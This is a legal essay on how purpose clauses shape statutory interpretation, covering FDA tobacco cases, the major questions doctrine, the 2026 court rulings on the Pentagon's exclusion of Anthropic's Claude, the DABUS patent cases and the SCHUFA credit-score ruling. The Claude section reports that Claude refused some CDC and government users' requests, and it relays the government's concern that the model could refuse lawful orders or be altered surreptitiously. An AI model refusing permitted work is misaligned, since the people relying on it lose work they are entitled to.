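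Chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the statement a second aim when he said comments would help the FTC write a final policy that advances the president's goal of "expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence". *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), written for a digital rights group, urges the agency to return to its mission of protecting consumers. In England, Ferguson's remark might be evidence of an improper purpose under *Padfield*. American courts similarly bar agencies from relying on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. But the FTC also gives a consumer-protection reason, and a challenger would have to show that reason was not the real one.

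The statement would not bind courts even if finalized. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, and that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The exception was an ordinary case about exaggerated claims for a chatbot. Comments closed on 31 July, and Broadband Breakfast was still calling the statement "proposed" at the end of November. Colorado had replaced its law in May with a version based mainly on giving people notice, before any court ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The administration therefore lost its chance of an early ruling on the original law.

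### Cigarettes and the purpose of drug law

Unlike the FCC in *Comcast*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a broad operative provision. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 defines drugs to include articles, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades the FDA had said that it had no power over cigarettes unless their makers claimed health benefits. In 1996 it concluded that manufacturers designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and it declared nicotine a drug and the cigarette a device for delivering it. It barred sales to anyone under eighteen and restricted advertising that might attract minors, but it didn't ban cigarettes.

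The Supreme Court struck down the FDA's tobacco rules by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that the "essential purpose" of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act was to ensure that every product the FDA regulates is safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. No cigarette could meet the Act's standard, so if the Act covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six laws about tobacco since 1965, all of which left adults free to go on buying it. O'Connor concluded that the Act did not cover cigarettes.

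The FDA had argued that it could leave cigarettes on the market because a ban would harm addicted smokers and create a black market. O'Connor called this "no substitute for the specific safety determinations" that the operative provisions required. She also quoted an older warning against letting concern for the public stretch the Act "beyond the point where Congress indicated it would stop".

Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought that cigarettes fit the Act's literal definition of a drug-delivery device and that the Act's basic purpose, protecting public health, supported including them. He read the Act as letting the FDA choose a remedy short of a ban. He objected that, on the majority's reading, a law aimed at unsafe drugs and devices did not cover one that the Court itself considered unsafe.

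Both opinions reasoned from the purpose of the same statute, but they defined that purpose at different levels of generality. Breyer took the purpose to be protecting public health, which any rule that reduces smoking would serve, whereas the majority thought the Act was meant to let only safe products be sold, so mild restrictions on a deadly product made no sense. Each side could have relied on half of the mission statement that Congress added to the Act in 1997, which tells the FDA to protect public health *by* ensuring that drugs are safe and effective. Breyer's reading seems better if one looks at the 1938 Act alone, because a regulator that can order a greater restriction can usually order a lesser one, but the majority's best evidence came from the later laws.

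One of those laws, which required warning labels on cigarettes, had a purpose clause declaring a policy of protecting "commerce and the national economy" as far as was consistent with informing the public about the dangers of smoking. O'Connor took this as evidence that Congress wanted tobacco to stay on the market. She used a purpose clause from one statute to narrow a power in another, which goes further than Stack's canon, since Congress had not enacted the two together. A regulator that reads only its own statute's purpose clause may therefore miss a clause in another statute that limits its power.

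### The Tobacco Control Act and e-cigarettes

Congress responded to the Court with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Section 3 lists ten purposes. The first is to give the FDA authority over tobacco products, and another is to continue to permit sales to adults while keeping tobacco from minors. This resolved the conflict that had led the Court to rule against the FDA in 2000. Congress backed these purposes with operative provisions. One forbids the FDA to ban all cigarettes, another defines a tobacco product as any product "made or derived from tobacco" for human consumption, and a third lets the FDA extend its rules to kinds of tobacco product that the Act doesn't name.

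A dispute over electronic cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid into a vapour, soon tested the new definition. The FDA had been blocking their import as unapproved drug-delivery devices. Sottera, which sold e-cigarettes under the name NJOY but did not market them as a treatment for smoking, sued. The FDA argued that *Brown & Williamson* protected only products, such as cigarettes, that Congress had addressed in specific laws. If the FDA was right, it could keep e-cigarettes off the market until their makers proved them safe and effective.

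The appeals court in Washington ruled for the company in *Sottera v. FDA* (2010). It held that the FDA could regulate e-cigarettes as drugs only if the seller made therapeutic claims. Otherwise, the agency had to regulate them as tobacco products, because their nicotine came from tobacco. Judge Garland agreed with the result but relied only on the 2009 definition. The FDA could still regulate e-cigarettes, but with weaker powers than it wanted, and it did not extend its tobacco rules to them until 2016.

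Some companies then switched to synthetic nicotine, which is not made from tobacco. Young people were using these products too, and protecting them was one of the Tobacco Control Act's purposes, but the Act's definition covered only products "derived from tobacco". Congress amended it in 2022 to cover nicotine from any source. In the cloning case *Quintavalle*, the judges could apply the law despite a similar phrase about fertilisation because the main noun, "embryo", still fitted, whereas the Tobacco Control Act made the source of the nicotine part of what defined a tobacco product.

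### From a reasonable reading to the best one

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* in a dispute over herring boats. A fisheries law let the government require boats to carry observers, and the agency had decided that some owners must also pay the observers, at up to about $710 a day. The Supreme Court held that judges must determine the best reading of a statute themselves and may not accept an agency's reading merely because the statute is ambiguous. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to set "reasonable" limits, but judges decide how far that discretion extends.

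A broad purpose clause is less useful to an agency now that courts no longer apply *Chevron*. Under *Chevron*, almost any reading that served a stated aim had a good chance of being upheld. Now the agency has to show that its reading is better than its opponent's. A general aim, such as protecting public health, may support several readings equally well. A more specific clause can still help a judge choose between them.

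The major questions doctrine further limits agencies by requiring clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Court found an early version of it in *Brown & Williamson*, where O'Connor doubted that Congress would have handed over the tobacco industry in "so cryptic a fashion". It named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency could set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it used this power to push the industry from coal towards cleaner sources. The Court accepted that the words could be read this way but required clearer authority. Purpose clauses are seldom clear enough, because legislators write them in general terms.

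Purpose clauses can also be used against an agency. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 states its purpose as assuring "safe and healthful working conditions" as far as possible. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, ordered large employers to require their staff to be vaccinated or tested weekly, a rule affecting about 84 million workers. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022). It held that the Act covers workplace dangers, not those of daily life in general, and cited the section containing the purpose clause as part of its evidence. The majority gave more weight to the word "working" in the Act than to "safe and healthful". Three dissenters thought that protecting employees from a new hazard was at the core of the agency's mission.

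Justice Barrett has defended the major questions doctrine as common sense. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a case about cancelling student loans, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. A babysitter who takes them to an amusement park for two days has arguably obeyed, but most people would think she needed clearer permission. Much like a purpose clause, the parent's instruction states a broad aim, and someone who states a broad aim may not want every means of achieving it. Justice Gorsuch instead defends the doctrine as a way of keeping major decisions with Congress. On his account, a judge might demand clear words even where the natural reading of a statute favours the agency.

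Justice Kagan objected in *West Virginia* that Congress writes broad powers because it can't foresee new problems and wants an agency to deal with them when they arise. This objection is serious for technology that didn't exist when Congress passed the law. Legislators in 1934 could not have named AI, so they can't have signalled anything by leaving it out. Kagan also accused the majority of abandoning textualism when it produced results they disliked. Barrett's version of the doctrine partly avoids that charge because judges applying it consider how a reasonable reader would understand the words. Gorsuch's version remains open to the charge because it lets judges override the best reading.

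The justices remain divided over the major questions doctrine, as *Learning Resources v. Trump* showed in February 2026. A 1977 law lets presidents "regulate" imports during an emergency caused by a foreign threat, and President Trump used it to impose tariffs. The Court ruled against him six to three. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Kagan and two other justices reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The law's aim of letting presidents respond to foreign threats did not expand the power to regulate imports to include taxing them.

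A statement of aims can also help an agency's power survive a constitutional challenge if Congress requires the agency to follow it. The FCC runs a fund, paid for by telephone companies, that subsidises service for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes. Challengers argued that Congress had given the FCC so much discretion in setting the charge that the scheme was unconstitutional. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Kagan's majority disagreed, partly because section 254, unlike the policy statements in *Comcast*, orders the FCC to base its policies on a list of principles, such as affordable rates. The list guided the FCC and limited what it could collect money for.

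Under the model statute, the Authority's limit on chatbot conversations might count as a major question if many millions of people used companion chatbots. A court would then look for a clear grant of authority over mental health, and "safety standards" in section 2 might not be clear enough. Section 1 would weaken the Authority's case further, because its only stated aim is reducing physical injury.

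Federal agencies that want to remove state AI rules face the same obstacles as agencies that want to impose their own. If the FCC claimed that section 253 let it override state laws on hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots, it would be claiming power over a very large industry under a provision about telecommunications services. *Learning Resources* suggests that it could lose both with justices who apply the major questions doctrine and with those who simply read the statute's words. A narrower ruling against one state law that stopped companies from using AI to run their networks would have a better chance, but even that ruling might not bind every court. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in civil enforcement cases need not follow the FCC's interpretation of a statute. In June 2026, the FCC was asking whether federal trial courts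 would have to follow its proposed limits on fees.

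## Two court rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, the family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic, and reached opposite results. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. Each statute permits exclusion only for a particular aim, which Congress wrote into an operative provision.

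Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

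On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

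### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, was part of the defence authorization act for 2011 and can be used by the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the heads of civilian agencies can use it too. Both define a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may interfere with technology the government relies on, but they differ in how they describe who might interfere and what the interference would be.

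| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may interfere | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
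| Technology covered | National security systems | Certain information technology products and the information on them |

Under either statute, the official must also conclude in writing that excluding the supplier is "necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk" and that no milder step would reasonably suffice. The first requirement states an aim, as a purpose clause does, but it is also a condition of using the power. If a secretary excluded a supplier to save money, a court could set the decision aside without first settling how much weight a purpose clause deserves. Protecting national security in some other way would not be enough either, so a secretary could not exclude one supplier to frighten others into signing contracts, even if the military badly needed those contracts.

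A weakness of the requirement is that it uses the defined term "supply chain risk". Its meaning depends on that definition, so a judge can't use it to decide what counts as such a risk.

The two statutes also set different procedures. Section 4713 normally requires the agency to notify the supplier and let it respond before the decision, though an urgent national security interest can justify delaying these steps. Section 3252 does not require this, but the secretary must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

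### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Judge Lin held that the text of section 3252 "is directed at covert acts or hacks", and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is doing neither. The Senate report on the original bill supported her reading. It described a growing risk that suppliers would introduce "counterfeit or malicious code" and other defects into military systems. The Department's 2012 instructions, issued soon after the law passed, referred to sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

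Lin also reasoned from the law's structure. Congress let the secretary skip the usual procedures for barring a contractor, presumably because most adversaries are foreigners with no constitutional right to those procedures. If he could apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or hard to trust, contractors' usual protections would mean little. Lin thought this would also "gut" the requirement that an exclusion be necessary to reduce supply chain risk. She thus used the stated aim to confirm a reading she had already drawn from the definition.

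The Department had little evidence to support the designation. Its reasons came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it, and the Department stopped relying on that concern. Lin also found the Department's conduct hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same product, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

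Lin set the designation aside. The Department conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Lin found that officials had acted to punish the company for its public criticism, and held that this was retaliation, which the First Amendment forbids. An English court might call it an improper purpose. But Lin stressed that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

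### The Department's case

The Department's main argument is that elected officials and their appointees should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Michael wrote in his memo that contract terms stricter than the law give Anthropic an "operational veto". He later said that in December 2025 the company's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of their limits. A commander under attack might not have time to call, and the company might refuse the exception.

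The Department could also point to two past incidents. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin gave neither much weight. Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, officials planning an operation might reasonably want to know in advance whether a model will refuse.

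Anthropic cannot change a deployed model, but it could still influence later models because it trains them. Government lawyers argued that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect its moral judgments. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the Department tests new models and decides when to deploy them. The Department would reply that those suppliers have not objected to some of its lawful plans. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

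Finally, the Department said that its ordinary buying powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since other companies build Claude into what they sell to the military. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that existing rules seemed to cover risky subcontractors.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) gave the view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Department's position. He agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War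 Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records the Justice Department's assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department.

These are good reasons for a military to prefer a different supplier. They fit section 3252 poorly, because a company that announces what its product won't do is acting unlike a saboteur, who needs the customer not to know. Section 4713 gave the Department a stronger basis for the exclusion.

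### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court in Washington had already declined in April to suspend the exclusion. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a conflict. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June and that Anthropic challenged the reaffirmation too.

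On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit rejected both of Anthropic's challenges by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a risk covered by section 4713. He focused on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which it trains to follow a written "constitution" of principles. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

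This made the case look different from the one Lin had decided. She asked whether Anthropic might tamper with its product and found no evidence that it would, while Katsas was concerned that the product might refuse an order while working exactly as its maker intended. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* had quoted him in May as saying, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

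Anthropic argued that Congress meant to guard against hostile states and other bad actors, so the definition must require ill intent. The majority disagreed, for reasons set out in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The judges read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires a bad motive or secrecy, so the relevant question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

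The majority's reading has respectable support in the text. "Maliciously" appears next to "introduce unwanted function", and Congress could have attached it to "manipulate" as well. "Any person" also includes people who are not adversaries. But the majority reads "manipulate" so broadly that the earlier verbs become nearly redundant, because someone who sabotages a product or secretly extracts data from it will usually be controlling some part of it. When a list begins with "sabotage" and ends with "or otherwise manipulate", an ordinary reader would probably expect the last item to resemble the first.

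Judge Henderson dissented. She applied the same rules of construction, also considered the legislative history, and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

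Her warning would apply well beyond AI. Suppose a company sells the army mapping software licensed for a hundred users, and the software locks out the hundred-and-first. The company has used its control over the product to refuse a use. The army would still have to show that excluding the company was necessary and that no milder measure, such as buying more licences, would be enough. That requirement meaningfully limits the army in an easy case like this one, but less so when the dispute concerns weapons and judges hesitate to question the military.

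The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation, and that giving notice soon after the decision was sufficiently fair. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the determination itself on 19 March, sixteen days after it was dated.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), warns that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has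 reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The government had also appealed Lin's earlier preliminary order in the section 3252 case, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under section 4713.

### Wording, deference and purpose

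The statutes' wording explains much of the difference between the rulings. To uphold the exclusion under section 3252, Katsas and Rao would have had to call Anthropic an "adversary" that might "subvert" military systems, and neither word has a neutral dictionary meaning. Lin would have found it harder to rule against the exclusion under section 4713, because of both its verbs and its notice requirement. She thought Congress had left advance notice out of section 3252 because it expected foreign enemies. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to reply, which suggests that its drafters expected some of the suppliers to be ordinary companies.

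But Henderson's dissent shows that the wording did not require the majority's result. Congress may have chosen "any person" in 2018 to cover dangerous people who are not foreign enemies, such as a programmer at an American supplier who sells criminals a way into the supplier's software. That would explain the change in wording without treating an honest supplier as a risk.

The majority said it owed the Department "more deference" on assessments of national security. It interpreted the definition independently, as *Loper Bright* requires, but deference mattered when it applied that definition. If motive is irrelevant, a judge has to ask whether Claude might fail to do something the military needs, and few judges would trust their own prediction over the Department's. Lin had to ask whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage its models. She wrote that even "maximum deference" could not help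 the Department on that question, because it had given no articulable reason to suspect sabotage. Under her narrower definition, the Department needed more evidence before a court would defer to it.

Purpose influenced the majority less than it did Lin and Henderson, who both used legislative history to identify the danger that had worried Congress. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to other threats. He accepts that legislative history cannot decide a case alone. But legislators often respond to one danger with words that cover several, and the change from "adversary" to "any person" is some evidence that they did so in 2018. The necessity requirement's aim of reducing supply chain risk could not resolve the disagreement, because each court could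 apply it using its own idea of that risk.

### Would a purpose clause have helped?

If the 2018 Act had opened by stating that its purpose was "to protect federal information systems from sabotage and espionage", the clause would count under the prefatory-materials canon only if "manipulate" had more than one permissible meaning. It seems to, since the word can mean operating something, as a pilot manipulates an aircraft's controls, or influencing someone deceitfully, as a swindler manipulates a victim. The clause would favour the second meaning, so a textualist judge who accepted that the word was ambiguous would have a reason to rule for Anthropic. If the judge thought the dictionary had settled the meaning, the clause would not affect the ruling.

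Stack's canon would help Anthropic less. The majority's reading would not defeat the stated purpose, because excluding a supplier that bargains openly does not leave the government exposed to spies. Schauer's reasoning would be stricter, because it would let the Department exclude suppliers only *for the purpose of preventing sabotage and espionage*. The Department would then need some evidence of sabotage or espionage.

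An Australian judge, who must choose the reading that best achieves the purpose, could decide either way. The Department's best purposive argument is probably that sabotage is hard to prove in advance, and a definition that ignored motive would let officials remove a suspected saboteur without proving intent. However, *Carr* warns that legislatures seldom pursue an aim regardless of the consequences, which here would include excluding honest suppliers.

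Legislators might easily have written a broader clause, such as one "to protect national security and the reliability of government technology". Such a clause would have favoured the Department, which could have argued that a model that refuses lawful orders is unreliable. A purpose clause could therefore have changed the D.C. Circuit's result only if it had been fairly specific and had persuaded one more judge that "manipulate" was unclear.

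Lin would probably have reached the same result with either clause. The narrow one would have confirmed her reading, and under *Sturgeon v. Frost* the broad one could not have overridden the word "adversary". But the narrow clause might have made her ruling easier to defend on appeal, because she could have cited enacted text instead of a Senate report, which many textualist judges distrust.

Amending the definition would be more dependable than any purpose clause. If Congress agreed with Henderson, it could add the words "an adversary" to section 4713 or state that refusing a contract term is not manipulation. If it agreed with the Department, it could create an express power to exclude suppliers that restrict lawful military uses, and decide what notice they should get before being excluded.

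## How the purposes of patent and privacy laws have been applied to AI

The statutes in the Anthropic cases had no general purpose clause. Australia's Patents Act gained one in 2020, and in 2021 a judge relied on it to hold that an AI system can be an inventor, but an appeal court reversed the decision. In the same few years, European and Canadian judges read privacy laws broadly enough to cover automated credit scores and facial recognition. All these laws used general words that did not mention the new technology, so the difference in results needs explaining.

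### DABUS and the objects clause

In 2019, Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for a patent on a food container and devices for attracting attention. He named DABUS, an AI system he owned and ran, as the inventor. An Australian regulation requires applicants to give "the name of the inventor", and the patent office told him to name a human. He argued that DABUS qualified, but the Deputy Commissioner of Patents disagreed, and the application lapsed.

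Under section 15 of the Patents Act, a patent can go to a person who is the inventor, a person entitled to have the patent assigned to them, a person who "derives title to the invention from the inventor", or the legal representative of any such person who has died. Thaler sought the patent for himself as the owner of the machine, DABUS, and nobody suggested that DABUS could own a patent. The Act does not define "inventor", so the dispute was over whether the word covers a machine.

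The Act's object, set out in section 2A, is to provide a patent system that "promotes economic wellbeing through technological innovation and the transfer and dissemination of technology" and balances the interests of producers, owners and users of technology and the public. The Deputy Commissioner had not considered section 2A because he found section 15 unambiguous.

In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that it is a mistake to consider an objects clause only when the text is ambiguous, and that judges should always consider it. Section 15AA, Australia's general rule on interpreting statutes by their purpose, also applies whether or not the text is ambiguous.

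Beach first argued from language that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whoever or whatever performs an action, like "dishwasher". "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and came to mean a machine when machines could do the same work. Beach thought "inventor" could change in the same way. Australian courts had already let the legal concept of an invention widen with technology, and he saw little sense in doing that while restricting who or what could make one.

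Beach then reasoned from section 2A that patents on machines' inventions would reward innovation "irrespective of whether the innovation is made by a human or not" and encourage computer scientists to build creative machines. Without patents, owners might keep the inventions secret, which would work against the aim of spreading technology. If only a human could be an inventor, some inventions would have no inventor and nobody could patent them, a result he called the "antithesis" of the Act's object.

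Beach also borrowed an example from the law professor Ryan Abbott. Someone asks an AI system to design a phone battery that lasts twice as long, and it produces a complete design. If the law requires a human inventor, the first person to notice that the design is good, perhaps an intern who reads the printout, might be named as the inventor. Beach thought it more realistic to call the system the inventor. Thaler could still own what his system invented, much as a farmer owns a cow's calves.

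The argument is weakest where it moves from promoting innovation to granting these patents. A patent encourages invention by letting its owner stop everyone else from using the idea for a time, so a patent system can hold back innovation by granting too many patents as well as too few. Section 2A does not indicate whether patents on AI inventions would help or hinder innovation. The Commissioner of Patents drew the opposite conclusion from the same clause, arguing that its second sentence was about balance and that a human inventor was part of the balance Parliament had struck. Beach also addressed the fear that machines would flood the patent office with applications, answering that a person must make each application and so would have ultimate control over it. That settles who is responsible for the applications but leaves open how many there would be.

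The clause's history supports each side in part. The government's explanatory memorandum, the Parliament of Australia's *Intellectual Property Laws Amendment (Productivity Commission Response Part 2 and Other Measures)* (2019), records that the Productivity Commission, an official advisory body, had recommended an objects clause to help the patent system adapt as new technologies emerge, which seems to support Beach. But the memorandum also says that the clause will help courts where the text is "uncertain or ambiguous" and will not affect the existing requirements for a patent. Ministers evidently wanted the clause to keep the law flexible without changing any result, and it is hard to see how one clause could do both.

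### The appeal

In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), five judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously reversed Beach's decision on the Commissioner's appeal. They began with section 15. Its first category is a *person* who is the inventor, which they took to mean a human being. The other categories, on a natural reading, cover people who get their rights from that inventor. Someone entitled to an assignment must ultimately receive it from the inventor, and a machine without a legal identity cannot assign anything. Thaler's argument would have required the judges to give "inventor" one meaning in the first category and a wider one in the third.

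The court found the same assumption throughout the history of patent law. Australia's patent statutes of 1903 and 1952 referred to an "actual inventor", who might be dead or living abroad. Nineteenth-century English judges had described a patent as a reward for the inventor's ingenuity. The court admitted that none of the earlier cases had considered a machine, but all of them treated an invention as the product of a human mind.

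The court barely discussed section 2A in its own reasoning. It accepted that policy can inform the reading of a statute, but called the text the surest guide. Near the end it warned judges against starting from a policy they find desirable, "imputing that policy to the legislation", and then calling it the statute's purpose, as it thought Beach had apparently done.

That criticism is a little unfair to Beach, who started from a purpose that Parliament had enacted and added his own belief that patents for machines' inventions would serve it. A better objection is Chief Justice Gleeson's point in *Carr* that a law's general purpose does not show how far the law goes. Everyone in Thaler's case agreed that patents should promote innovation. The dispute was over whether the Act did this by rewarding the owners of machines, and section 2A is too general to settle that.

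The appeal judges also relied on a purpose. They thought patents exist to reward human ingenuity, which they drew from case law and history. They did not explain how this purpose relates to the object Parliament had enacted two years earlier, which does not mention humans or ingenuity. Nor did they ask which reading of "inventor" would *best achieve* that object, as section 15AA requires, although they cited the section. They would probably answer that section 15AA helps a judge choose among readings the text allows, and that the structure of section 15, the operative provision, allowed only one.

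Beach's argument also depended on a gap in the law that the court doubted existed. He had assumed that if DABUS was not the inventor, nobody was. The parties had agreed, for the purposes of the case, that Thaler was not the inventor, but the court pointed out that who counts as an inventor is a question of law, which the parties had never explored. Thaler owned the machine, paid for its upkeep and held the copyright in its code, and some or all of these facts might have affected whether he was the inventor.

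The same agreement led the High Court of Australia to refuse Thaler permission to appeal on 11 November 2022, which ended the case. *AI-generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia* (Hamer, John and Moloney, 2022) explains that the judges thought the case was unsuitable for deciding the question because they could not examine whether Thaler himself was the inventor. *Thaler (DABUS) is donged Down Under* (2022), a post on the Australian intellectual property blog IPwars, quotes Justice Edelman as saying at the hearing that without argument on this point the judges were "groping in the dark". He also thought Beach's worry had merit, remarking that if Thaler was not the inventor there was a "significant hole" in section 15.

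Edelman suggested that Thaler could have raised the question more easily by naming himself as the inventor. IPwars notes that an applicant might then have to name someone they do not believe to be the inventor, and could later lose the patent for naming the wrong person. The patent office would seldom be able to tell whether the named person was the inventor. The High Court left the appeal court's ruling in place without endorsing it. Thaler also lost in the UK Supreme Court and, over copyright, in the United States.

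### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide what counts as a "decision".

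SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts by grouping each person with others who have similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ went to court.

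The Court held that SCHUFA's production of the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though in ordinary speech the lender made the decision by refusing the loan. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court found the word broad enough to include a calculated probability. It cited a recital under which a decision "may include a measure". It also relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

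The Court then confirmed this reading by considering the provision's context and aim. Article 22 has no purpose clause of its own. The Court inferred its aim, protecting people against the particular risks of automated processing, from the safeguards around it and from the same recital. One of those safeguards is Article 15(1)(h), which entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and thought companies might use it to get around Article 22.

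The Court's argument from purpose is stronger than Beach's. He had to predict how patents would affect research, whereas the Court could find the gap by reading two provisions together and asking who held the information. The Court also had an easier word to interpret, because "decision" can describe one stage of a process and Article 22 does not require the decision-maker to be the one who signs the contract. If the article had referred to a decision "to grant or refuse credit", the argument from purpose would have conflicted with its wording, as in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*.

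The ruling has drawbacks. Treating scores as decisions means that the GDPR prohibits them unless an exception applies. The German law that might supply an exception regulated the use of scores, not their production, and the Court left that problem to the German judges. It is also unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts a lot of uncertainty. It notes that some commentators, including Hamburg's data protection authority, have applied the ruling to AI systems generally, even though a system's output may be only one factor among several. It also suggests that the Court took a broad approach because of the risk of a gap in legal protection, which may allow later courts to distinguish situations without that risk.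 For example, a firm that tests job applicants with its own software can explain the results itself, so applicants would still have someone to ask under a narrower reading.

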